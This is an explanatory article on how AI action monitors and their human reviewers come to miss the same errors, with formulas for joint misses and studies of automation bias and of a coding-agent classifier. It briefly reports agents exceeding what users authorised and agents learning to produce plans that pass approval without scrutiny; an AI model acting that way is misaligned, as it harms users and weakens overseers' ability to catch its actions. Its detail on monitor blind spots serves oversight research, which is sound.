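# How AI monitors and their human reviewers lose independence from each other

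## A monitor, its reviewers and the training loop between them

An AI monitor is a model that examines cases such as medical scans, bank transactions, uploaded videos or the actions of another AI system, and marks some of them as suspect. Usually a person then checks the marked cases, and some organisations use that person's decisions to train the monitor's next version. The arrangement relies on the person and the monitor making different mistakes, so that each catches some of the other's. But people who work with a monitor every day may begin to accept its judgments, and a monitor trained on their decisions may begin to copy them, until both overlook the same errors.

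### One command and its label

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes an approval gate for a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Suppose the agent is trying to repair a broken project and proposes the command "git reset --hard", which returns the code to its last committed version and discards any newer work.

The monitor, which Turan calls a guard, reads the command and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is below a set threshold, the command runs at once and nobody sees it. Otherwise, the command waits for a reviewer, a person who checks cases, usually with the monitor's assessment in view. For example, if the threshold is 50 and the command scores 60, the reviewer sees the command with a warning beside it and approves or rejects it. This decision is a verdict, meaning a judgement of whether the case is a problem.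 The monitor has already given its own verdict by flagging the command.

Both can miss a real problem, here a command that wipes out a day's work, or raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless. These errors are seldom equally harmful. Turan rates the harm of a needless interruption at 1 and the harm of letting a catastrophic action run at 50. On those figures, a gate that faces only safe and catastrophic actions should stop for human review whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in fifty. This calculation assumes that the reviewer will catch every catastrophic action the gate sends. Turan mainly argues that they won't, because every interruption uses up some of their limited attention.

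Turan's gate ends with the person's decision. A training loop adds two steps. First, the organisation stores the verdict with the command as a label, which is a recorded answer used to train or test a model. Later, engineers retrain the monitor, adjusting its internal parameters so that its scores fit the accumulated labels better. If reviewers approved most commands of this kind, the new monitor will score such commands lower. The command that once scored 60 might now score 40, in which case it runs without a reviewer seeing it.

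Commercial coding agents already have the first half of this arrangement. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a separate AI agent judges any action that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex may work freely. OpenAI calls this agent a reviewer, although it does a monitor's job. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 720 needed a decision, the monitor denied 7, and 3 of the denials ended with a question to the user. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar design. A classifier checks each action, and the program goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Trębacz and colleagues track how often users override the monitor, but neither their paper nor Anthropic's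 announcement mentions using overrides as training data.

*A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete loop in a Google system for moderators who search long videos for policy violations. A model scores each short stretch of video for each kind of violation. The system uses a threshold to turn the scores into suspect segments, ranks them, and marks a few on the timeline before the moderator opens it. The moderator accepts or rejects each suggestion and can add segments that the model missed. The system logs these responses, and the labels go into the next round of training.

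### Why organisations build the loop

Moderators at Google had hundreds of fine-grained policies to remember and limited time for each video, which restricted how many labels they could produce. Deodhar and colleagues built a system that marks segments of a video in advance, because people find it easier to check or correct a suggestion than to annotate from nothing. Moderators can therefore produce more labels in the same working day. Rejected suggestions are also useful, because they give the model clear examples of harmless content. The models improved as the extra labels came in, as measured on labels that moderators had produced without the pre-marked segments. Another reason to keep retraining was that policies and uploaded videos change, so a fixed model gradually becomes outdated.

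Review capacity is also limited. Anthropic's engineers explain in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who are constantly asked for approval stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends capping each reviewer's workload and leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. It also advises organisations to reserve a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills and partly because those decisions are valuable training data.

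Retraining is itself a form of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, and it lists retraining among the interventions. The loop is also hard to condemn outright because an organisation that collected its reviewers' corrections and never used them would leave known faults in place.

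### Two directions of influence

The monitor and its reviewers influence each other. A flag can make a reviewer suspicious of a case, and the absence of a flag can reassure them, so their judgment can move toward the monitor's within seconds. Reviewers influence the monitor more slowly, through the labels it is trained on, but the effect reaches every later case that resembles the labeled ones. For example, a monitor that learns from many wrong approvals of destructive commands will repeat the mistake wherever similar commands appear.

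Co-adaptation occurs when reviewers adjust to the monitor and engineers retrain the monitor on the reviewers' verdicts. It is a special case of what Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, describe for recommendation systems, where users' choices become training data and the trained system shapes their next choices. Pedreschi and colleagues note that such loops are hard to study because the available data typically record what users chose but not the recommendations they saw first, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. A proper study needs a record of each recommendation, reaction and retraining. The operator of a monitor can keep such a record, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls for versioned records that link each verdict to the monitor configuration behind it.

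### How the loop can corrupt its own evidence

To find out whether a monitor is improving, its operator has to compare the monitor's verdicts with something more trustworthy. Medical researchers call this the reference standard, meaning the verdicts that a study treats as true when it scores a test. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, note that such studies assume a perfect reference standard but rarely have one. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, use dental X-rays to explain that the choice of standard also determines what a score means. If researchers grade a model against a dentist's reading of the same image, the score measures agreement with the dentist and doesn't account for disease that the image fails to show.

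The easiest reference standard to obtain for a monitor is usually its reviewers' own verdicts. Sometimes the outcome later provides another standard. In Turan's example of bank fraud, an organisation can eventually check both the model and the person against what happened, then rely on whichever predicts better. Many judgements about agent actions or borderline posts cannot be checked this way, and competent reviewers disagree about them. The same people's verdicts may then be used both to train and to test the monitor, so the test can miss an error in the labels. This can happen in three ways.

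A reviewer who has seen the monitor's opinion may record a label that partly repeats it. Radiologists know two versions of this problem. In diagnostic review bias, a positive result on the test under study leads readers to search the reference examination harder. In incorporation bias, the test result forms part of the reference standard, which Pavlou and colleagues warn makes the test look more accurate than it is. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a corresponding danger for agents that learn from user approval. A tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation reads fluently, training treats the approval as a success, and the agent learns to produce plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

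**The case is never checked.** Commands below the threshold run without review, so nobody records a verdict on them. Suppose the monitor flags 60 of 100 dangerous commands. If reviewers look only at flagged commands and judge them all correctly, the records will contain 60 dangerous commands, all flagged, and the monitor will seem to have missed none. Pavlou and colleagues call this partial verification bias. The problem gets worse if engineers label unreviewed commands as safe. Deodhar and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of marked violations in a video is only weak evidence that it contains none, because the moderator may not have watched the relevant part. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, and a policing model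 gets crime data only from places where officers patrol. The paper adds that this particular loop does not exist if new examples enter the training data regardless of the model's decision.

**Acting on the verdict changes the outcome.** When a reviewer rejects a command, it never runs, and nobody learns whether it would have done harm. In other settings, acting on a prediction helps make it come true. Pagan and colleagues describe a lender whose model predicts that a borrower is likely to default. The lender charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely, and the next model trains on the default as though the original prediction had been right. The reverse can happen in hospitals, where an alarm brings prompt treatment, the patient stays well, and the alarm looks false in the record.

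### Two neighbouring problems

Co-adaptation differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated verdict instead of searching and judging for oneself. Automation bias can occur without retraining. A reviewer can defer to a monitor that has not changed for years, and will then leave the monitor's misses uncorrected. Retraining allows the reviewer's altered judgement to affect the monitor in turn, including any errors that the monitor did not make before.

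A different problem arises when developers train a model on model output with no person in between. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. They trained a language model on official reviews of scientific papers, had it write reviews of newer papers, and trained successor models on mixtures in which the share of machine-written reviews ranged from none to all. The usual worry is that such training makes unusual judgements disappear from one generation to the next. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping real data in the mixture reduced or prevented the decline in certain settings.

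Human reviewers appear to supply that real data, but how much they supply depends on how far they judge for themselves. If every reviewer repeated the monitor's verdict, the labels would carry people's names but contain only the monitor's output. Co-adaptation covers the wide range short of that extreme, where reviewers judge some cases themselves and repeat the monitor's verdict on others, and the stored label looks the same either way.

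### The question about the pair

Agreement between a monitor and its reviewer can rise because retraining has improved the monitor or because the reviewer has stopped looking, so rising agreement doesn't show whether the pair still catches errors that one alone would miss. Losing independence also doesn't necessarily let more problems through. A reviewer who defers to a more accurate monitor may make fewer mistakes than before, and Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can reduce a model's biases as well as reinforce them. To tell these possibilities apart, someone has to find the problems that both missed and compare their number with the number expected if their misses were independent.

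## What independent error-catching is and how to calculate its loss

Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of real problems, and a human reviewer who doesn't see the monitor's verdicts misses 20%. These percentages are their miss rates, the share of real problems that each judges harmless. Their misses are independent if knowing that one missed a problem doesn't change the odds that the other missed it. In that case, the reviewer will miss 20% of the problems the monitor missed, so 2% of all problems will get past both. Misses are rarely independent in practice. Even judges who work separately can miss the same problems, because some problems are hard for almost anyone to see.

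### The formula for joint misses

Let x be a case that contains a real problem, picked at random from those the system meets in use. Let m(x) be the probability that the monitor misses it, and r(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it in an unaided judgement, one formed without seeing the monitor's verdict. The averages of these probabilities over all such cases, E[m] and E[r], are the two miss rates. If the judges work separately, the chance that both miss a given case is m(x) times r(x). The average over all cases is

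E[m(x)r(x)] = E[m]E[r] + Cov(m, r)

The first term on the right is the 2% that independence would give. The second is the covariance, which is positive if cases that are hard for the monitor tend to be hard for the reviewer too, and negative if they tend to be easier for the reviewer. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied the formula to a specialist who reads mammograms and a program that marks suspicious features on them.

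An invented example shows how much the covariance can matter. In it, 80% of problems are ordinary and 20% are disguised. The monitor misses 5% of the ordinary problems and 30% of the disguised ones, or 10% overall. The table pairs the monitor with four possible reviewers.

| Reviewer | Ordinary problems missed | Disguised problems missed | Overall miss rate | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
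| Fooled by the same disguises | 10% | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| Equally good at both kinds | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Good at spotting disguises | 24% | 4% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Better with disguises, weak overall | 70% | 20% | 60% | 4% |

Three of these reviewers miss 20% of problems, yet the share that both the monitor and the reviewer miss ranges from 1.2% to 4%. An organisation that knew only the monitor's and the reviewer's separate miss rates could not tell these three reviewers apart. The weak reviewer makes different mistakes from the monitor, but so many of them that the pair catches no more problems than it would with the reviewer who shares the monitor's blind spot.

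### Programs that fail together

The theory behind the formula grew out of an argument about N-version programming, a method meant to guard against software errors. Several teams write the same program separately, then all the versions run at once and the majority result is used. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The method could make software very reliable if the versions failed independently, and its supporters generally assumed that they would if separate teams wrote them.

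Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently. They treated each program as a random pick from all the programs that people might write for a task, and defined an input's difficulty as the share of those programs that would fail on it. Two separately written programs fail independently on any given input, but across all inputs they do so only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, seeing one program fail is evidence that the input was hard, which raises the chance that the other program failed too.

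They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. They actually do so in 26%. The extra percentage point is the variance of the difficulty. When both judges find the same cases hard to the same degree, the covariance in the formula becomes a variance, which cannot be negative.

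One percentage point can have a large effect when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and causes no failures. The average program fails 0.58% of the time, and two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Low miss rates for both a monitor and its reviewer are therefore no evidence that their misses are independent. For another assumed spread of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need 17 programs to bring failures below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

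Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

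Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes that programmers in general might make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid mathematically but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. Programs from one university also shared failures with programs from the other. The program by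 the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several of the shared faults.

The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result holds for all software or that redundancy is useless. Redundancy can still help when failures are far from independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some individual programs.

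Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same pool. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption and let the programmers use different methods, so that an input could be hard for one method and easy for the other. The covariance can then be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if they were independent. This version fits a monitor and a reviewer better, because a trained model and a person differ more than two programming students do.

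Whether a particular pair gains from the difference has to be measured. Littlewood and colleagues mention one data set with a negative correlation, which they call contrived because it came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. They also warn against choosing the second judge for difference alone. Two programs written by the same good method can outperform a pair in which one program was written by a very different but unreliable method, for the same reason that the weak reviewer in the table adds so little.

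### A ratio for shared misses

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, turns the formula into a single number, the coincident-failure ratio. Ghanem defines it for an AI model that writes software and a second judge that checks the code. The numerator is the observed rate at which flaws get past both. The denominator is the rate that independence would give, which is the first model's flaw rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate on flaws from other sources. For a monitor and a reviewer, the ratio is

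observed rate of joint misses ÷ (monitor's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate)

A ratio of 1 means the misses are independent. A higher ratio means the monitor and reviewer miss the same cases more often than independence would predict, and a lower one means they do so less often. The reviewer who falls for the same disguises as the monitor has a ratio of 2, and the one who is good at spotting them has a ratio of 0.6. By the same kind of comparison, Knight and Leveson's programs failed together about ten times as often as independence would predict. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

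The same ratio is often easier to understand as the reviewer's miss rate on the problems the monitor missed, divided by the reviewer's miss rate on all problems. The reviewer fooled by the same disguises as the monitor misses 40% of the problems the monitor misses and 20% of all problems, so the ratio is again 2.

Ghanem recommends calculating it separately for each kind of flaw, because a checker may be independent of a model on memory errors but far from independent on access-control errors. Ghanem also recommends measuring it again whenever either model changes. An organisation that retrains its monitor on its reviewers' verdicts would therefore have to repeat the measurement after every round of retraining.

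The ratio can be misleading on its own. Joint misses cannot outnumber the misses of either judge, so the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two miss rates. At miss rates of 10% and 20%, the maximum is 5. A reviewer who approves everything has a miss rate of 100% and a ratio of 1, which counts as perfect independence from any monitor even though the reviewer catches nothing. The ratio therefore has to be reported with the reviewer's own miss rate. Both numbers also depend on finding problems that neither judge flagged, which ordinary review records do not contain.

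### What deference does to escapes

So far neither judge has seen the other's verdict. Once the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict, their chance of missing a problem depends on whether the monitor flagged it, and multiplying m(x) by r(x) no longer gives the right answer. Strigini and colleagues faced this problem with mammograms. Specialists were supposed to read the film alone before looking at the program's marks, but the researchers doubted that they would keep to this, even with the best intentions. They therefore replaced the specialist's single miss rate with two, one for cancers the program had marked and one for cancers it had not.

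In a simple model, the deference rate, d, is the share of cases in which the reviewer adopts the monitor's verdict without judging the case. In the remaining cases the reviewer judges unaided, and their misses are independent of the monitor's. The monitor misses 10% of problems and the unaided reviewer 20%, as before. The effect of deference on the share of problems missed depends on who has the power to stop a case.

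Under an either-flag rule, a flag from either the monitor or the reviewer is enough to catch a problem. A problem escapes, or gets past the whole system, only if the monitor misses it and the reviewer then either defers or misses it too, so the escape rate is m × [d + (1 − d) × r]. Under a reviewer-decides rule, the reviewer can overrule the monitor in both directions, so the escape rate is the reviewer's overall miss rate, d × m + (1 − d) × r.

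| Deference rate | Escapes, either flag stops the case | Escapes, reviewer decides | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 15% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9.2% | 11% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10 |

When the reviewer defers completely to the monitor, escapes become five times as common under the either-flag rule but half as common under the reviewer-decides rule. Under the either-flag rule, the reviewer can catch problems the monitor misses, and deference removes that second check. Under the reviewer-decides rule, only the reviewer's decision counts, so deference replaces the reviewer's judgment with the monitor's. This reduces escapes only if the monitor is the better judge. A reviewer who missed only 5% of problems unaided would double that rate by deferring completely.

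Under both rules, the reviewer's miss rate falls from 20% to 10% as deference grows. An organisation that scored its reviewers on known problems would see them getting steadily more accurate. With an either-flag rule, it might treat this as an improvement even though the reviewers had stopped catching problems the monitor missed.

The damage comes entirely from cases the monitor did not flag. If a reviewer with the final say accepted every flag but judged every unflagged case for themselves, only 2% of problems would get through. That is as good as the either-flag rule without deference, and far better than always or never deferring.

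In many real systems, the reviewer has no chance to catch what the monitor missed. Turan's gate, for example, sends a person only the flagged commands, so the reviewer can only add to the escapes by releasing a flagged problem. With the same miss rates, 28% of problems would escape if the reviewer never deferred to the monitor and 10% if they always did. A reviewer in that position is useful because they release harmless commands, so counting only escapes will make them look harmful.

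False alarms also complicate the either-flag rule. Suppose each judge independently flags 5% of harmless cases. Together they stop 9.75% of harmless cases if the reviewer never defers and 5% if the reviewer always does. Full deference therefore removes 4.75 needless stops per 100 harmless cases, but it adds 8 escapes per 100 dangerous ones. With Turan's weights of 50 for a catastrophe and 1 for a needless interruption, full deference would do less total harm wherever harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones by more than about 84 to 1. Many monitored systems could have a ratio that high, so losing a working second check may sometimes reduce total harm.

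When the reviewer makes the final decision, improving the monitor helps only as far as the reviewer responds to it. Strigini and colleagues gave an example, with made-up but realistic numbers, of a program that marks possible cancers for a human reader. In it, 90% of cancers were easy to see, and the reader missed 18.9% of all cancers. Reducing the program's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their original rate lowered the reader's overall miss rate only to 18.7%, because the reader did nearly as well on those cases without a correct mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1%, even though they were only a tenth of the total.

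Strigini and colleagues take the reader's miss rate when the machine failed and subtract the reader's miss rate when it succeeded. This difference, which is also the quantity behind the result above, gives a rough way to detect deference. In the simple model, it equals the deference rate. At d = 0.5, the reviewer misses 60% of the problems that the monitor missed and 10% of those it caught, a difference of 50 percentage points. Real records are harder to interpret because the same gap appears when some cases are easy for both judges and others are hard for both, even if the reviewer ignores the monitor.

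### People and a classifier on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published counts that allow the calculation for a real monitor. It had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode.

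| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic, which sells the product, published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not protecting their own work, so they were probably less careful than a developer would be. But they did not see the classifier's verdict, so the two rates come from separate judgements.

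If the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. The actual number was 110, so the coincident-failure ratio is about 1.10. People missed so many commands that the ratio could not have gone above 1.16, so 1.10 is further from independence than it looks. The overlap is clearer in the catches, since people caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the 1,053 tests were independent of each other, chance would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one study in a hundred. Some of the commands probably looked harmless, which made both people and the classifier more likely to miss them.

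The same figures support Strigini and colleagues' warning about detecting deference. The testers missed 95% of the commands that the classifier allowed and 85% of those it blocked. Under the simple model, these rates would imply a deference rate of about 9%, although no tester had a verdict to defer to.

The testers' low catch rate was still a bigger problem than the misses they shared with the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. With the same overall catch rate and full independence, they would have caught about 16. A reviewer who caught half would have stopped 58. Independence adds little when a reviewer seldom notices danger. If a flag from either the classifier or a tester had been enough to block a command, the testers would have cut escapes only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers had made the final decision, 86% of the commands would have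 run, compared with 11% if they had always deferred to the classifier.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Deference to the classifier cannot explain the drop, because the testers never saw its verdicts. At a 5% catch rate, even a fully independent reviewer would catch only about 6 of the classifier's 116 misses.

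Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Among real sessions flagged for review by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study because another model graded the sessions and they were not a random sample of either mode, but the difference is in the same direction.

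The classifier's advantage varies with the type of case. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier then in use missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

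Users know what they meant to authorise, so an attentive user could catch the errors this classifier tends to miss. The paid testers had little of that knowledge because the project was not theirs. The 52 actions are not a reliable basis for estimating how often real users would catch such errors, since some were added to the collection because an employee had refused them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

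## Why reviewers defer to a monitor, and why deference grows

Unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, most reviewers see the monitor's verdict, which can lead them into two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem that an automated aid they rely on also failed to flag. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong warning or instruction despite available information that contradicts it.

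### A flight simulator with a fallible assistant

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while pressing the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. They faced 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

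Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. The other students had only the gauges and map.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
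|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while the others missed an average of 0.2 of the same six. The students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called the result a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, because its correct announcements helped them more often than its failures hurt them. On these figures, the aid would have stopped being useful only if it had failed on about one event in five, assuming the students kept using it the same way. That calculation counts every event equally, but an aid that failed mainly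 on the most dangerous events could do more harm than good at a much lower failure rate.

Few of the students who obeyed the aid thought it was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. In a later experiment, Skitka found that crews of two made as many errors as people working alone.

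### Where the attention goes

Someone may obey an instruction even when a gauge on the same screen, which they know to be accurate, contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributed this to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to whatever an automated system seems to be handling. In the flight task, the joystick needed constant attention, so it was tempting to wait for announcements instead of checking the gauges.

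This explains both kinds of error. Without an announcement, nothing prompts the person to search, and they have already stopped searching routinely. When an instruction is wrong, they may not check it, or they may look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and beginners make these errors.

Some of the results of Skitka's experiment fit this account less well. If the aid had freed attention for the joystick, the students who had it should have followed the target more closely, but they didn't. They also reported working just as hard as the students without it. Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that the difficulty of checking an automated answer may be enough to cause it. Busy reviewers are probably more likely to defer,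 but giving them a single task wouldn't necessarily stop them from deferring.

### Wrong advice to doctors

Students in a simulator have little at stake and no expertise to fall back on. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them and use conventional references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

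Three graders, who didn't know which group a physician belonged to, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Those in the flawed group named the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others.

These averages probably understate the effect of each piece of wrong advice, because the flawed group got error-free advice on half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the flawed group scored 23 to 28 points lower on the rest. But every physician had access to AI advice, so Qazi and colleagues could not tell whether flawed advice was worse than none.

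Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, so that they could compare each expert's judgement with and without AI. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells that one DNA sequencing method requires.

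In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to agree with it on the wrong side of the line. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong without the AI switched to agree with it on the right side. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' percentage estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI's help.

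Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided, so we can't tell how many. The experts also mostly deferred only in part. A statistical model of their final estimates gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. The deference rate in the previous section simplifies this behaviour by treating each case as either fully deferred or fully judged. When the final answer is yes or no, a partial shift changes the verdict only in cases that were already close.

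### The same mistake from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have lowered the physicians' scores. The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no group that received mistaken suggestions from a senior colleague, which might have done as much damage as those from ChatGPT.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports this comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already labelled right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the mark and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

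In the harsh version, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 points from it when the suggestion came from an algorithm. Leaving the suggested mark unchanged would have put them 3 points away. After statistical adjustment, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the algorithm label added 0.30 points to the gap, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. In the lenient version, the gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an algorithm, according to Silicon Canals' account of the paper, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

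The objection therefore seems largely right about the size of the effect. Teachers stayed far too close to a wrong mark even when they thought a person had given it, although all the information they needed was on the screen. But the label mattered when the mark was harsh, so the objection doesn't explain everything. The experiment also had no group without a suggested mark, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the suggestion and how much from the teachers' own marking habits.

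Silicon Canals reports that the teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. They also rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague. In the harsh version, Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. But they asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their marks, so some teachers may have rated the algorithm highly because they had just kept its mark.

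The objection matters less for a monitor and its reviewer than for a theory of automation bias, because the reviewer's misses become more like the monitor's whenever the reviewer accepts its errors, whatever the psychological reason. But it does matter to anyone hoping to solve the problem by replacing the monitor with a human first reader, since reviewers might defer to that person almost as much.

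How much people defer varies with the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found clear automation bias in some studies and little or none in others. They suspect that poor task descriptions and too little testing with the systems' intended users explain part of the disagreement.

### When deferring is sensible

A reviewer who is less accurate than the monitor can often reduce errors by deferring to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which physicians scored 74% without the language model GPT-4 and 76% with it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better on those cases by submitting its answers.

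Checking less can also be safe in practice. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The reading workload fell by 44%. Many missed cancers would have been diagnosed between screening rounds, but such diagnoses were no more common in the AI group.

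People sometimes defer too little to an AI and check too little at the same time. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Telling such people to trust the AI less might therefore make their answers worse, unless it also made them work harder.

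Effort is the other part of the case for deference. Suppose 1% of cases contain a problem, and the monitor misses 10% of problems and flags 5% of harmless cases. Only about one in 940 unflagged cases then contains a problem. If q is that probability, r the reviewer's own miss rate, H the harm of an escape and c the cost of checking one case, then checking an unflagged case is worthwhile when

q × (1 − r) × H > c

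A reviewer who misses 20% of problems would have to check nearly 1,200 unflagged cases to catch one. At a minute per case, this would take about 20 hours. The effort is worthwhile if the problem would destroy a company's database, but probably not if it is a mildly offensive comment.

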